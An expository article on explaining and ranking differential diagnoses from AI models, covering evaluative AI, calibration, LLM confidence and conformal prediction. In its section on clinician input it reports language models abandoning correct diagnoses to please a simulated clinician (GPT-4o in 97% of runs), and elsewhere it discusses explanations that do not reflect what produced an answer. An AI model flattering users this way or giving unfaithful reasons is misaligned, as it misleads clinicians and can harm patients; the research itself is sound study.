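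All of these methods require the software to have the right foil. Battefeld and colleagues designed ASCODI, a system for neurologists whose patients have briefly lost consciousness, so that a physician could ask why it rated a diagnosis less likely than she did. She enters her own hypotheses and drags the patient's findings onto them, which gives the software a record of where her assessment and its own differ. The system was also meant to warn her when she tried to reject a viable diagnosis, and to detect premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis before considering reasonable alternatives. Much of this was still a plan in 2024. The part meant to detect such errors was unfinished, and the paper includes no evidence that physicians diagnose better with the system.

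### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that explaining the first diagnosis may be the wrong goal. In his view, a contrastive explanation is a way to persuade the clinician. It gives reasons to prefer the software's recommendation to each rival, but doesn't cover what might be right about the rival or how two rivals compare with each other. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the software gives evidence for and against each hypothesis the clinician wants to consider and does not necessarily recommend one.

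His illustration is a mock-up of software for diagnosing skin lesions. It has seven possible diagnoses and highlights three as likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. The clinician selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. She sees the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has a certain colour and scarring, and sometimes bleeds) and the evidence against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). She can then open either of the other two and compare.

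Miller thinks showing probabilities could fix a clinician's attention on the most likely diagnosis, much as a recommendation does. He suggests highlighting all diagnoses within a certain distance of the top one, perhaps without their probabilities. The breathless patient's doctor would then see pneumonia and heart failure side by side, without learning which the model ranked first.

Miller supports the idea with research on how experts decide. In one study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept every option open did little better. The most successful trainees formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Software that only gives reasons for its first choice doesn't help clinicians look for such evidence.

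Miller's criticism that explanations are used to persuade applies to many explanations in use, but contrastive explanations don't have to be persuasive. The table of weights for pneumonia against heart failure includes the raised peptide, which is the strongest single entry and counts against the diagnosis the model ranked first. An explanation becomes one-sided when designers show only the rows that support the model's ranking. Miller also allows evaluative systems to present evidence for one hypothesis rather than another. The larger difference is that in those systems the clinician chooses which two hypotheses to compare, and the display doesn't recommend either.

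### How people used the evidence

Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 lay people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each person judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age and location. A statistical model computed the weight of evidence that each feature provided for each price band. The researchers chose six houses that the model predicted correctly and six that it predicted wrongly. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and the third saw the evidence for all three bands without a prediction.

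| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time for the task, in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score penalizes people for being confident and wrong. The group that saw evidence for every band did best on it, and the difference from each of the other groups was statistically significant.

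Comparing the columns suggests that hiding the prediction caused the whole drop in overreliance, from 74% to 54%, because overreliance stayed at 54% when evidence for the rival price bands was added. Adding that evidence seems to have reduced underreliance instead, from 41% to 24%. People who saw reasons without knowing which price band the reasons supported often ignored them and relied on their own knowledge of houses. No group in the experiment saw both a prediction and the evidence for every band, which is the closest equivalent to a ranked list with reasons attached.

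The balance between the two kinds of error also depends on how often the model is right. Compared with people who saw a prediction, those who saw all the evidence followed a wrong model about 21 percentage points less often and rejected a right one about 7 points more often. If those rates held for a better model, hiding the prediction would lead to fewer correct answers overall when the model was right in more than about 76% of cases. This estimate assumes that everyone who avoided the model's wrong answer found the right one, which is the assumption most favourable to hiding the prediction. Real users might also rely more on a model they found accurate.

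In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for every band cited it more often than the other groups did, and some recognized that two bands had almost equal support. But evidence that clearly favored the wrong band misled them. For one house, all the evidence about the medium band supported it, and there was strong evidence against the high band. Every participant in that group chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

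*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) included a group that received both a recommendation and the evidence, and a group without AI. It found no significant gain in performance from the evaluative approach. Participants had to request the evidence and made limited use of it, evidently because many didn't ask. Miller had warned that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, although he expected that control over what they saw would encourage them to look.

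### Skin lesions and the cost in time

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the approach to skin images, where the inputs are pixels and a weight for each pixel would mean nothing to a doctor. The tool looks for visual concepts, such as irregular pigmentation, then calculates how strongly each supports or opposes a diagnosis. In a web interface of this type, described in the tutorial *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, the user picks one of seven diagnoses, sees the evidence for and against it, then uses sliders to divide the likelihood among all seven.

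The concepts are a weak point. *Domain 2*, the materials for a user study on skin cancer, lists seven concepts, including two named "irregular pigmentation" and one named "dark irregular pigmentation". If the software adds the weights of these three as though they were independent, it could count one dark patch three times. Another concept is lines made by hair, which is not a sign of skin disease. Le and colleagues suggest letting the clinician multiply each weight by her own estimate of the concept's importance and set hair to zero. This may improve her decision, but the adjusted total no longer explains the model's ranking, which depended on the hair.

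*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) presents a skin-cancer prototype that lets users correct the evidence. It uses a concept bottleneck model, a network that scores a set of clinical concepts and then derives the diagnosis from those scores alone. The final layer's weights therefore account exactly for that last step, and subtracting one diagnosis's weights from another's would give an exact contrast. The screen marks evidence that the user has confirmed in blue and unverified evidence in grey. A doctor can remove a blue-white veil that the model has wrongly detected from the evidence, so the display keeps her observations separate from the model's. The final layer can't show which pixels led the model to detect the veil.

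The main practical objection to this approach is that it takes time. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore, and he doubts that it will reduce mental effort. At one of his talks, all but three of more than 100 people said they would prefer an adviser who comments on their ideas to one who announces an answer. Yet in experiments he cites, people least liked the designs that made them think harder, even though those designs somewhat reduced overreliance.

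The groups in the house-price experiment did not differ significantly in the time they took, which counts against the objection. But the task was small, with 18 weights to read (three price bands by six features), whereas seven skin diagnoses and seven concepts give 49. A dermatologist with one doubtful lesion might well read the relevant weights, but an emergency doctor with a full waiting room is more likely to want the two or three findings that separate the leading diagnoses.

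### Reasons from a language model

A language model can write those two or three findings out in a sentence, with no table to read. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, tried to make such sentences more accurate with a procedure called Dual-Inf. It has four steps:

1. One language model reads the patient's findings, proposes diagnoses and gives reasons for each.
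2. Another receives only the proposed diagnoses and recalls the findings typical of them. For heart failure it might list swollen ankles, a raised natriuretic peptide and fluid in both lungs.
3. A third compares the two outputs with the patient's notes. It discards reasons that conflict with the recalled knowledge, adds reasons that the first model missed, and flags any diagnosis with fewer than three.
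4. The first model reconsiders the flagged diagnoses, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

To test this, the researchers assembled 570 short clinical notes from medical exercises in nine specialties. Physicians wrote a differential diagnosis for each note, averaging 4.6 diagnoses with about three reasons for each. The researchers used ten notes to develop their prompts and the other 560 for evaluation.

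With GPT-4 as the underlying model, Dual-Inf reached a diagnostic accuracy of 0.533, compared with 0.472 for the best competing method, which generates five lines of reasoning and keeps the most consistent answer. The gain in the accuracy of the reasons was larger, from 0.334 to 0.446. When Zhou and colleagues removed the step from diagnoses back to findings in an earlier version of the work, the accuracy of the reasons was 0.373, so that step accounts for a good part of the gain. The language models are old by now, so the absolute figures probably understate what current ones can do.

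More than half of the reasons were still wrong by this measure, which relied on marking by GPT-4o, another language model. Clinicians also rated the output for 100 notes, and scored Dual-Inf's reasons 3 or 4 out of 5 for usefulness on 58 of them, compared with 36 for the competing method. The most common fault was leaving out evidence. In a separate analysis of 100 faulty outputs, about 76 of Dual-Inf's lacked at least two pieces of evidence, compared with 89 for the competitor. The results for factual errors are unclear, because the paper claims that Dual-Inf reduced them but, as worded, gives Dual-Inf the higher count, 17 against 8.2.

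Dual-Inf explains why each diagnosis is on the list, but not why one is ranked above another. The physicians did not rank the diagnoses in their notes, so the data can't show whether a method ranks them well or explains the order correctly. The rule about three reasons also treats all reasons equally, so a decisive test result counts no more than a cough.

### Do the written reasons show what produced the ranking?

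An explanation is faithful if it reports what led the model to its output. Agreement with physicians doesn't establish this, since they would also accept the dense patch as the reason for a prediction that the model based on a scanner mark. Dual-Inf's scores are based on how well its reasons match those of experts, so they measure whether the reasons are medically sound.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. In *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*, researchers told four models to state whether a person had Parkinson's disease and then add three sentences of explanation. Those sentences cannot have influenced the diagnosis, because the model had already written it. They might still correctly describe how the model reached the diagnosis, but the study's high diagnostic scores are not evidence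 that they do.

Dual-Inf has a related problem. Its third model adds reasons that the first one missed, so some of the reasons a clinician reads played no part in the original proposal. The procedure counts these added reasons, so they can affect whether the diagnosis stays on the list, and to that extent the final text reflects the process. But the text doesn't show which reasons the system added later.

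When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can shape the answer, but other factors may shape it too. Hirosawa and colleagues (2026), citing earlier work, warn that fluent output may rest on incomplete reasoning or misleading associations between words. Their perplexity score can't show why a model ranked one diagnosis above another, because a separate model computes it.

Researchers can test a stated reason directly by editing the case and running the model again. Suppose a chatbot writes that it ranked pneumonia above heart failure because of the consolidation. If a researcher deletes the consolidation from the notes and the order and margin stay the same, the stated reason probably made no difference, unless another finding compensated for its loss. The researcher can also insert something that should not matter, such as the name of a ward with many pneumonia patients.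 If pneumonia then rises on the list and the written reasons never mention the ward, the explanation is missing a cause of the ranking. A doctor reading a single answer can't make these comparisons. She can check the stated findings against the patient's chart and catch an invented fever, but this won't show her whether the ward name affected the ranking.

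## What the runner-up reveals and conceals about the model

The usual measure of how close the runner-up came to first place is the margin, the first probability minus the second. For the breathless patient, the margin is 0.48 − 0.37, or 0.11. Entropy takes account of every probability on the list:

H = −Σ p_i × log p_i

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A list of four diagnoses has an entropy of 0 when one of them has a probability of 1, and 2 bits when each has a probability of 0.25. The breathless patient's list has an entropy of 0.51 + 0.53 + 0.37 + 0.15, or 1.56 bits.

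Lists with the same margin can have very different entropies:

| Patient | Probabilities | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless patient | 0.48, 0.37, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.11 | 1.56 bits |
| Patient with two likely diagnoses | 0.55, 0.44, 0.01, 0 | 0.11 | 1.06 bits |
| Patient with four likely diagnoses | 0.34, 0.23, 0.22, 0.21 | 0.11 | 1.97 bits |

For the patient with two likely diagnoses, a test that separates them would nearly settle the case. It would help less with the patient who has four, because the third and fourth have a combined probability of 0.43.

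Neither the margin nor the entropy shows whether the first diagnosis is correct. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) makes this point about the margin, and *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* makes it about entropy. The latter study had language models estimate where in the brain patients' seizures began, then converted the entropy of the estimates into a confidence score. Better prompts raised the score, but the models could still be confident and wrong.

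### Which diagnoses the network treats as similar

Which class comes second is also informative. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) points out that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers show how it generalizes. The network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but still one many times higher than its probability of being a carrot. The network learns these similarities as a side effect of learning the correct answers.

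Researchers trained a small network to reproduce the probabilities that a large network gave to each possible digit for images of handwritten digits. In one experiment, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probability that the large network gave to "3" for other digits, such as a 2 shaped like a 3. At first the small network chose "3" too rarely. After the researchers raised its score for that class by a constant, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

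If heart failure is often the runner-up to pneumonia, the diagnostic model probably has difficulty distinguishing the two. But diseases that are similar to the model may not be medically similar. When Hinton and colleagues grouped the classes that an image network often predicted together, one group contained several kinds of bridge and also "chimney". Two diseases can likewise look alike on an X-ray but have unrelated causes and treatments.

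The lowest-ranked predictions are less reliable. Hinton and colleagues noted that training puts almost no constraint on very negative scores, so these scores could be very noisy, though they might also contain useful information. A clinician should not give much weight to the difference between probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001.

An absurd runner-up can expose a fault that isn't apparent from the first diagnosis. Suppose a model gives a 70-year-old a probability of 0.55 for pneumonia and 0.30 for respiratory distress syndrome of the newborn, a disease of premature babies. Pneumonia alone would have looked reasonable. The second entry suggests that the model ignores age or that someone entered the age wrongly, and either mistake could also affect the first diagnosis. If the newborn disease had come second with only 0.004, it might have been noise, since some diagnosis always comes second.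 A sensible runner-up doesn't rule out a fault, as the scanner-mark model showed.

### Removing or splitting a diagnosis

The probabilities and their order also depend on how the designers divided up the possible diagnoses. Suppose that they remove heart failure from the breathless patient's model and leave the other raw scores unchanged. Softmax now divides the whole probability among the three remaining diagnoses, so pneumonia rises to 0.48/0.63, or 0.76. Alternatively, suppose that they keep heart failure but split pneumonia into a bacterial and a viral form:

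| | Original list | Heart failure removed | Pneumonia split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.48 | 0.76 | Bacterial 0.26, viral 0.22 |
| Heart failure | 0.37 | Not on the list | 0.37 |
| COPD exacerbation | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| First diagnosis | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Heart failure |
| Margin | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Entropy | 1.56 bits | 0.96 bits | 2.04 bits |

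The patient's findings are the same in all three columns. Removing heart failure makes the model look much more certain of pneumonia, although there is no new evidence for pneumonia. Retraining a real model without heart failure would probably change its other scores too, so the exact figures would differ. But the first probability can still be high because the model's list of diagnoses lacks a plausible alternative.

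Splitting pneumonia in two puts heart failure first, by the same margin that pneumonia had before, though the combined probability of the two pneumonias is still 0.48. If the doctor asked why heart failure ranked above bacterial pneumonia, a complete answer would have to mention that the designers had made this split, because no finding in the patient's notes would explain the change of order.

Software can add the probabilities of related diagnoses before ranking them, but the right grouping depends on the decision. A doctor deciding whether the patient has an infection or a failing heart needs the combined probability of 0.48. If she is deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics, the 0.26 for bacterial pneumonia is more useful, because antibiotics don't treat viral pneumonia.

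### Patients who do not fit the list

When a patient has a disease outside the list, such as severe anaemia, the raw scores may all be low, but softmax discards this possible warning. Subtracting 5 from each of the breathless patient's raw scores would give −2.23, −2.49, −3.61 and −5, but the probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the differences between the scores. A patient who matches none of the diagnoses well can therefore receive the same probabilities as one who closely matches the first two.

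Designers can add a class for everything else. Hinton and colleagues did something similar with networks that specialized in a few easily confused classes, combining all the others into a "dustbin" class. Such a class would let a diagnostic model give a high probability to "none of these". But the model would have to learn the class from the other diseases in its training data, so it might still rank pneumonia first for a disease that was not among them.

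When a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, strong evidence for heart failure lowers the model's probability for pneumonia, even if the evidence for pneumonia is unchanged. A nearly even split could mean that the patient has one disease or the other, or that she has both and needs treatment for both.

Some models compute a separate probability for each disease by applying the sigmoid function, 1/[1 + exp(−z)], to each raw score z, so the probabilities don't have to sum to one. Such a model could give a patient a probability of 0.85 for pneumonia and 0.80 for heart failure. The small margin doesn't mean that the two diagnoses compete, because confirming one would not exclude the other.

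### Two reasons for a near tie

Even when a patient has exactly one of the listed diseases, a near tie can arise in two ways. The patient's findings may be ambiguous, as when the model was trained on thousands of people with the same findings, of whom about 48% had pneumonia and 37% had heart failure. Or the training data may have included hardly anyone like this patient, so that the model's probabilities are little more than a guess. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

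A model can give its top two diagnoses probabilities of 0.48 and 0.37 either because the case is ambiguous or because it lacks relevant training data. A further test may resolve an ambiguous case, but when the model lacks relevant data, the doctor would do better to give its ranking little weight and perhaps ask a specialist.

Engineers can look for the difference by training several models on the same data from different random starting points. For the ambiguous patient, each model should give roughly the original list. For the unfamiliar patient, two models might produce these lists:

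| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | COPD exacerbation | Pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The averaged list has an entropy of 1.56 bits, while the two separate lists have a mean entropy of 0.94 bits. The difference of 0.62 bits measures how much the models disagree, and it would be close to zero for the ambiguous patient. Displaying the average hides this disagreement. Displaying one model alone is worse, because it would make an unfamiliar patient look like a clear case of pneumonia or heart failure. Even when the models agree, the data may be poor, because models trained on the same records can share the same gap.

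Random starting points make a practical difference to networks' predictions. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their initial settings. A single network classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and averaging the predictions of all ten raised this to 61.1%. Averaging can produce such a gain only if the networks make somewhat different errors.

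A near tie is especially easy to reverse in this way. Pneumonia's raw score is only 0.26 higher than heart failure's, so retraining reverses their order if it shifts the gap by more than 0.26 in favour of heart failure. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05, the shift would have to exceed 2.89. After a software update, a doctor could therefore see a different diagnosis ranked first for a patient whose findings have not changed.

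Language models also have trouble recognizing diagnostic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested this ability on hospital records. The best off-the-shelf model had an accuracy of 0.057, while models given extra training for the task reached 0.594 to 0.658.

### Calibration below first place

A model can be well calibrated for its first diagnosis and badly calibrated for its second. Suppose the model gives 100 patients the same list as the breathless patient. If 48 have pneumonia, 29 have a COPD exacerbation, 20 have heart failure and 3 have a pulmonary embolism, the model's probability for pneumonia is right, but its probability for heart failure is far too high, and COPD should have been the runner-up.

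The usual test of calibration would miss this. As *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) explains, it considers only the top prediction for each case. Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, define calibration for any rank r:

P(the r-th choice is correct | its probability is σ) = σ

If the runner-up's probabilities are calibrated, the second diagnosis should be correct in 37% of the cases where its probability is 0.37. Reliable estimates for lower-ranked classes are particularly important in medicine, where a doctor may want to know the probability of an unlikely disease.

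Engineers often correct calibration by temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number T. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. Gupta and colleagues measured its effect on two networks that classify everyday photographs into 1,000 classes. Their measure of error is roughly the average gap between the displayed probability and the observed frequency, in percentage points:

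| Network | Rank | Error before scaling | Error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | First | 5.72 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet-161 | Second | 1.69 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-152 | First | 6.54 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-152 | Second | 1.79 | 1.15 |

Scaling removed almost 90% of the calibration error for the top prediction but less than 40% for the runner-up. The runner-up's error was smaller to begin with, partly because its probabilities were smaller. Scaling worked well for both ranks on some simpler image sets, so a hospital would have to test the runner-up's calibration on its own model.

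The second-highest probability can never exceed 0.5, so one possible remedy is to calibrate the model specifically for that range. *Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) did this for skin-lesion classifiers by choosing the temperature, T, for probabilities below 0.5. This reduced calibration error in that range more than ordinary temperature scaling did, and kept much of the benefit above 0.5.

Corrections can also fail when the software moves to another hospital. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes chest X-ray models that researchers calibrated on one collection of images and tested on another. Overall calibration changed little and inconsistently, but in all four settings the models became more confident in their wrong predictions.

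### Stated probabilities from language models

A clinician can get a ranking from a language model in at least three ways. She can ask it to write a percentage beside each diagnosis. She can run the same case many times and count how often each diagnosis comes first. Or she can ask once for a list ordered from most to least likely.

Counting a model's first choices over repeated runs can give a different runner-up from the second entry in its written lists, even for the same patient. Suppose pneumonia comes first in 12 of 20 runs and heart failure in the other 8. By count, heart failure is the runner-up, with a frequency of 40%. But the model generates the second entry of each list after the first, and the first affects it, so the 12 lists that begin with pneumonia might usually have pulmonary embolism second. The model might also write "85%" beside pneumonia every time, although pneumonia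 came first in only 60% of runs.

Stated percentages have performed poorly in several tests. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested two open models on sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure, using the records of 660 hospital patients. They scored each method by how often it gave a patient with the disease a higher probability than a patient without it, so guessing would score 50%. The stated percentages scored 50.9% on average. Probabilities computed from the tokens for "yes" and "no" scored 49.9%, and all of these probabilities fell between 0.323 and 0.337. A conventional classifier trained on the same kind of records did better on every disease.

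Both language models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, on small patches of bowel tissue. Its stated confidence was mostly between 0.9 and 1.0, but its accuracy was about 40%. Recalibration changed every value from 0.95 to 1.00 into 0.41. The average confidence then matched the accuracy, but the values no longer helped to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, because the model had expressed almost the same confidence in all of them.

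Average calibration can also hide overconfidence in close cases. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the model was somewhat underconfident overall. Its confidence was typically 75% to 85% in conditions where it was always correct. When signs of Alzheimer-type disease and depression competed, it was right in only four of nine trials, but its mean confidence was still 73%. Nine trials are very few, but this is the kind of case in which a clinician most needs a reliable second probability.

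*DDx-TRACE* (2026) evaluated whole lists of diagnoses. In 191 difficult brain and spine imaging cases, 13 models requested scans and then named four diagnoses with probabilities that summed to one. A judge classed each diagnosis as correct, an acceptable alternative, or neither. The average score implies that the models placed about 53% of their final probability on diagnoses that were neither correct nor acceptable. The share was about 41% for GPT-5.4 and about 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on this measure. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, and may have favoured its own wording or reasoning.

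Asking a model for several guesses may make its stated confidence better calibrated. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which language models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were better calibrated when they had to give several guesses with a probability for each. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tried several prompts for getting models to state their confidence on medical images, and reports that only those asking for several guesses consistently helped.

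### Repeated answers and changing lists

Asking a model the same question several times and counting how often each answer appears avoids relying on the percentages it states. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, this method was better calibrated than stated confidence but took more computation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on non-medical questions. With 20 answers per question from GPT-5-mini, the model's stated confidence, after recalibration, predicted correctness better than agreement among the answers did. Even so, that confidence was similar for right and wrong answers.

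A frequency measures how consistently a model gives an answer, not how often the answer is correct. The frequency also depends on the sampling temperature. When the temperature is close to zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, so one diagnosis can come first in nearly every run even if another was almost as probable.

*The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini each gave the same diagnosis in every trial of a case, across 52 invented cases and reworded versions with the same meaning, but points out that a consistent diagnosis can still be wrong. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran 518 exam questions and 90 rare-disease cases 100 times with each of five prompts and three models. The similarity of the responses did not correlate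 with diagnostic accuracy. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that, on hard clinical problems, models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly.

The runner-up can also change between runs while the first diagnosis stays the same. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of lists outside medicine, uses two measures that would only partly detect this: the share of all distinct items that appear on both lists, and whether the lists have the same first item. Suppose one run gives pneumonia, heart failure, COPD and embolism, and the next gives pneumonia, embolism, severe anaemia and heart failure. The lists share three of five diagnoses and have the same first one, but the runner-up has changed from heart failure to embolism. A test of software that displays two diagnoses should therefore check the second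 position separately.

### When the clinician suggests a diagnosis

The list can also change because of what the clinician has already written. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model first received the case alone. In other runs it also received a clinician's differential diagnosis and proposed next steps, with an instruction to do its own analysis. One version of the differential came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, while a misleading version omitted it.

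The model's list had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's in 93.5% of runs with the expert's input, up from 65.8% without it. The correct diagnosis appeared on the list more often in every configuration, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain probably came from copying, since the text given to the model contained the correct answer.

The misleading input reduced the share of lists with the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. The correct diagnosis also came first significantly less often in 13 of the 21 configurations. The effect varied greatly between models. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 29.8 points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro with extended reasoning was essentially unaffected.

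Models that resisted bad suggestions often resisted good ones too. When a simulated clinician argued for a diagnosis, GPT-4o switched to the correct one in every run where it had been wrong, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one in 97% of runs. GPT-5 with extended reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in about 6% to 7% of runs, but it accepted a valid correction in only about 27%.

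In tests on three models, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning largely restored the correct diagnoses that the models had missed because of misleading input, without removing the benefit of expert input. For models that readily adopt suggestions, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's list before entering any human reasoning. If the breathless patient's doctor mentions embolism first and the model then ranks it second, she can't tell whether it ranks there because of the findings or because of her suggestion.

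## Which alternatives to show, and how many

Designers have to decide which of a model's diagnoses to display. They can show a fixed number, usually two or three, or every diagnosis above a chosen probability. They can also show a prediction set, a list of variable length that should contain the correct diagnosis in a chosen share of cases. Or they can rank diagnoses by probability multiplied by the harm of missing them.

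The rules produce different lists for the breathless patient (0.48, 0.37, 0.12 and 0.03) and for a clear-cut patient to whom the model gives 0.90 for pneumonia, 0.05 for heart failure, 0.04 for COPD and 0.01 for pulmonary embolism:

| Rule | Breathless patient | Clear-cut patient |
|---|---|---|
| Always two | Pneumonia, heart failure | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| Always three | Pneumonia, heart failure, COPD | Pneumonia, heart failure, COPD |
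| Probability of at least 0.10 | Pneumonia, heart failure, COPD | Pneumonia |
| Prediction set, cutoff 0.70 | Pneumonia, heart failure | Pneumonia |
| Prediction set, cutoff 0.90 | Pneumonia, heart failure, COPD | Pneumonia |
| Top three by probability times harm | Pneumonia, heart failure, embolism | Pneumonia, embolism, heart failure |

Showing a fixed number of alternatives is predictable, but it gives both patients the same list even though one case is much less certain. A threshold adapts to the case, but it works as intended only if the probabilities are calibrated. For example, doubling the breathless patient's raw scores would cut COPD's probability from 0.12 to 0.04 and take it off the list. Only the harm-weighted rule shows embolism to either patient's doctor.

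### Weighting by harm

With invented harms, the calculation for the breathless patient is:

| Diagnosis | Probability | Harm if missed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.48 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Heart failure | 0.37 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.03 | 100 | 3.0 |
| COPD exacerbation | 0.12 | 5 | 0.6 |

Each product is the expected harm of ignoring that diagnosis. Embolism moves up to third and replaces COPD in a list of three. Embolism stays ahead of COPD as long as its harm is above 20, so this result doesn't depend much on the exact value.

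The rule is less reliable for very rare diseases. A disease with a probability of 0.0003 and a harm of 10,000 would also score 3.0, but a model's smallest probabilities can be little more than noise. Designers could set a minimum probability, or ask clinicians to write a fixed list of dangerous conditions for each main symptom. They should also count only the harm that a correct diagnosis would prevent. Missing an untreatable disease usually harms the patient less than missing an equally severe one that a drug would cure.

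Showing embolism may also lead the doctor to order a scan. Suppose 100 patients have the same list as the breathless patient and the probabilities are calibrated, so three of them have an embolism. If a scan detects 90% of embolisms and wrongly reports one in 5% of other patients, scanning everyone would find 2.7 embolisms on average and produce nearly five false alarms. Patients with false alarms might then take blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

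On the same scale, scanning the breathless patient prevents an average of 0.03 × 0.9 × 100, or 2.7, units of harm, while scanning the clear-cut patient prevents only 0.9. A scan is worthwhile if it prevents more harm on average than it causes, including harm from radiation, delay and false alarms. If a scan causes 1.5 units of harm, the doctor should scan the breathless patient but not the clear-cut one, even though embolism ranks higher on the clear-cut patient's harm-weighted list.

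A place on the list is therefore a reason to consider a diagnosis, but testing for it is a separate decision. Sometimes the doctor can dismiss embolism after a few questions. But if doctors tend to order a test for every serious condition listed, a harm-weighted list could do more harm than good.

### Conformal prediction

The usual way to build a prediction set is conformal prediction, which uses past cases to choose the cutoff. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure. Applied to diagnosis, it has four steps:

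1. The developers collect n calibration cases, which are past cases with known diagnoses that they did not use to train the model.
2. They score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the cutoff.
4. For a new patient, the software calculates 1 minus the probability of every diagnosis and includes each diagnosis whose result is no higher than the cutoff.

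With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th lowest calibration score. The breathless patient's diagnoses score 0.52, 0.63, 0.88 and 0.97. A cutoff of 0.70 includes pneumonia and heart failure, and one of 0.90 adds COPD. The cutoff is different from coverage, which is the share of cases in which the set includes the correct diagnosis. A cutoff of 0.70 might give 90% coverage for one model and 80% for another.

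This version builds the prediction set with the threshold rule but derives the threshold from data. A cutoff of 0.70 admits every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. The method doesn't need calibrated probabilities. If the model is overconfident, its mistakes produce high scores among the calibration cases, and these raise the cutoff.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. The argument fails if the new patient comes from a different population, for example because another hospital has adopted the software.

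The length of a set can be misleading. The patient with four likely diagnoses has probabilities of 0.34, 0.23, 0.22 and 0.21. A cutoff of 0.70 admits only diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.30, so the set contains only pneumonia, and a highly uncertain case looks settled. If no diagnosis reached 0.30, the set would be empty. Cresswell and colleagues' experiments used a variant called RAPS, which adds up the probabilities from the top of the list and so tends to produce longer sets for ambiguous cases.

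### Coverage of rare diseases

The guarantee is an average across all patients, so it can fail for patients with a particular disease. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients have a pulmonary embolism. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 900 of the other 970 patients and for none of the 30, coverage is 90%, and the software meets its guarantee despite missing every embolism. This could happen with a cutoff of 0.90 if the model never gives this rare disease a probability as high as 0.10. Cresswell and colleagues also warn that the guarantee may not hold within subgroups, such as the cases that receive large sets.

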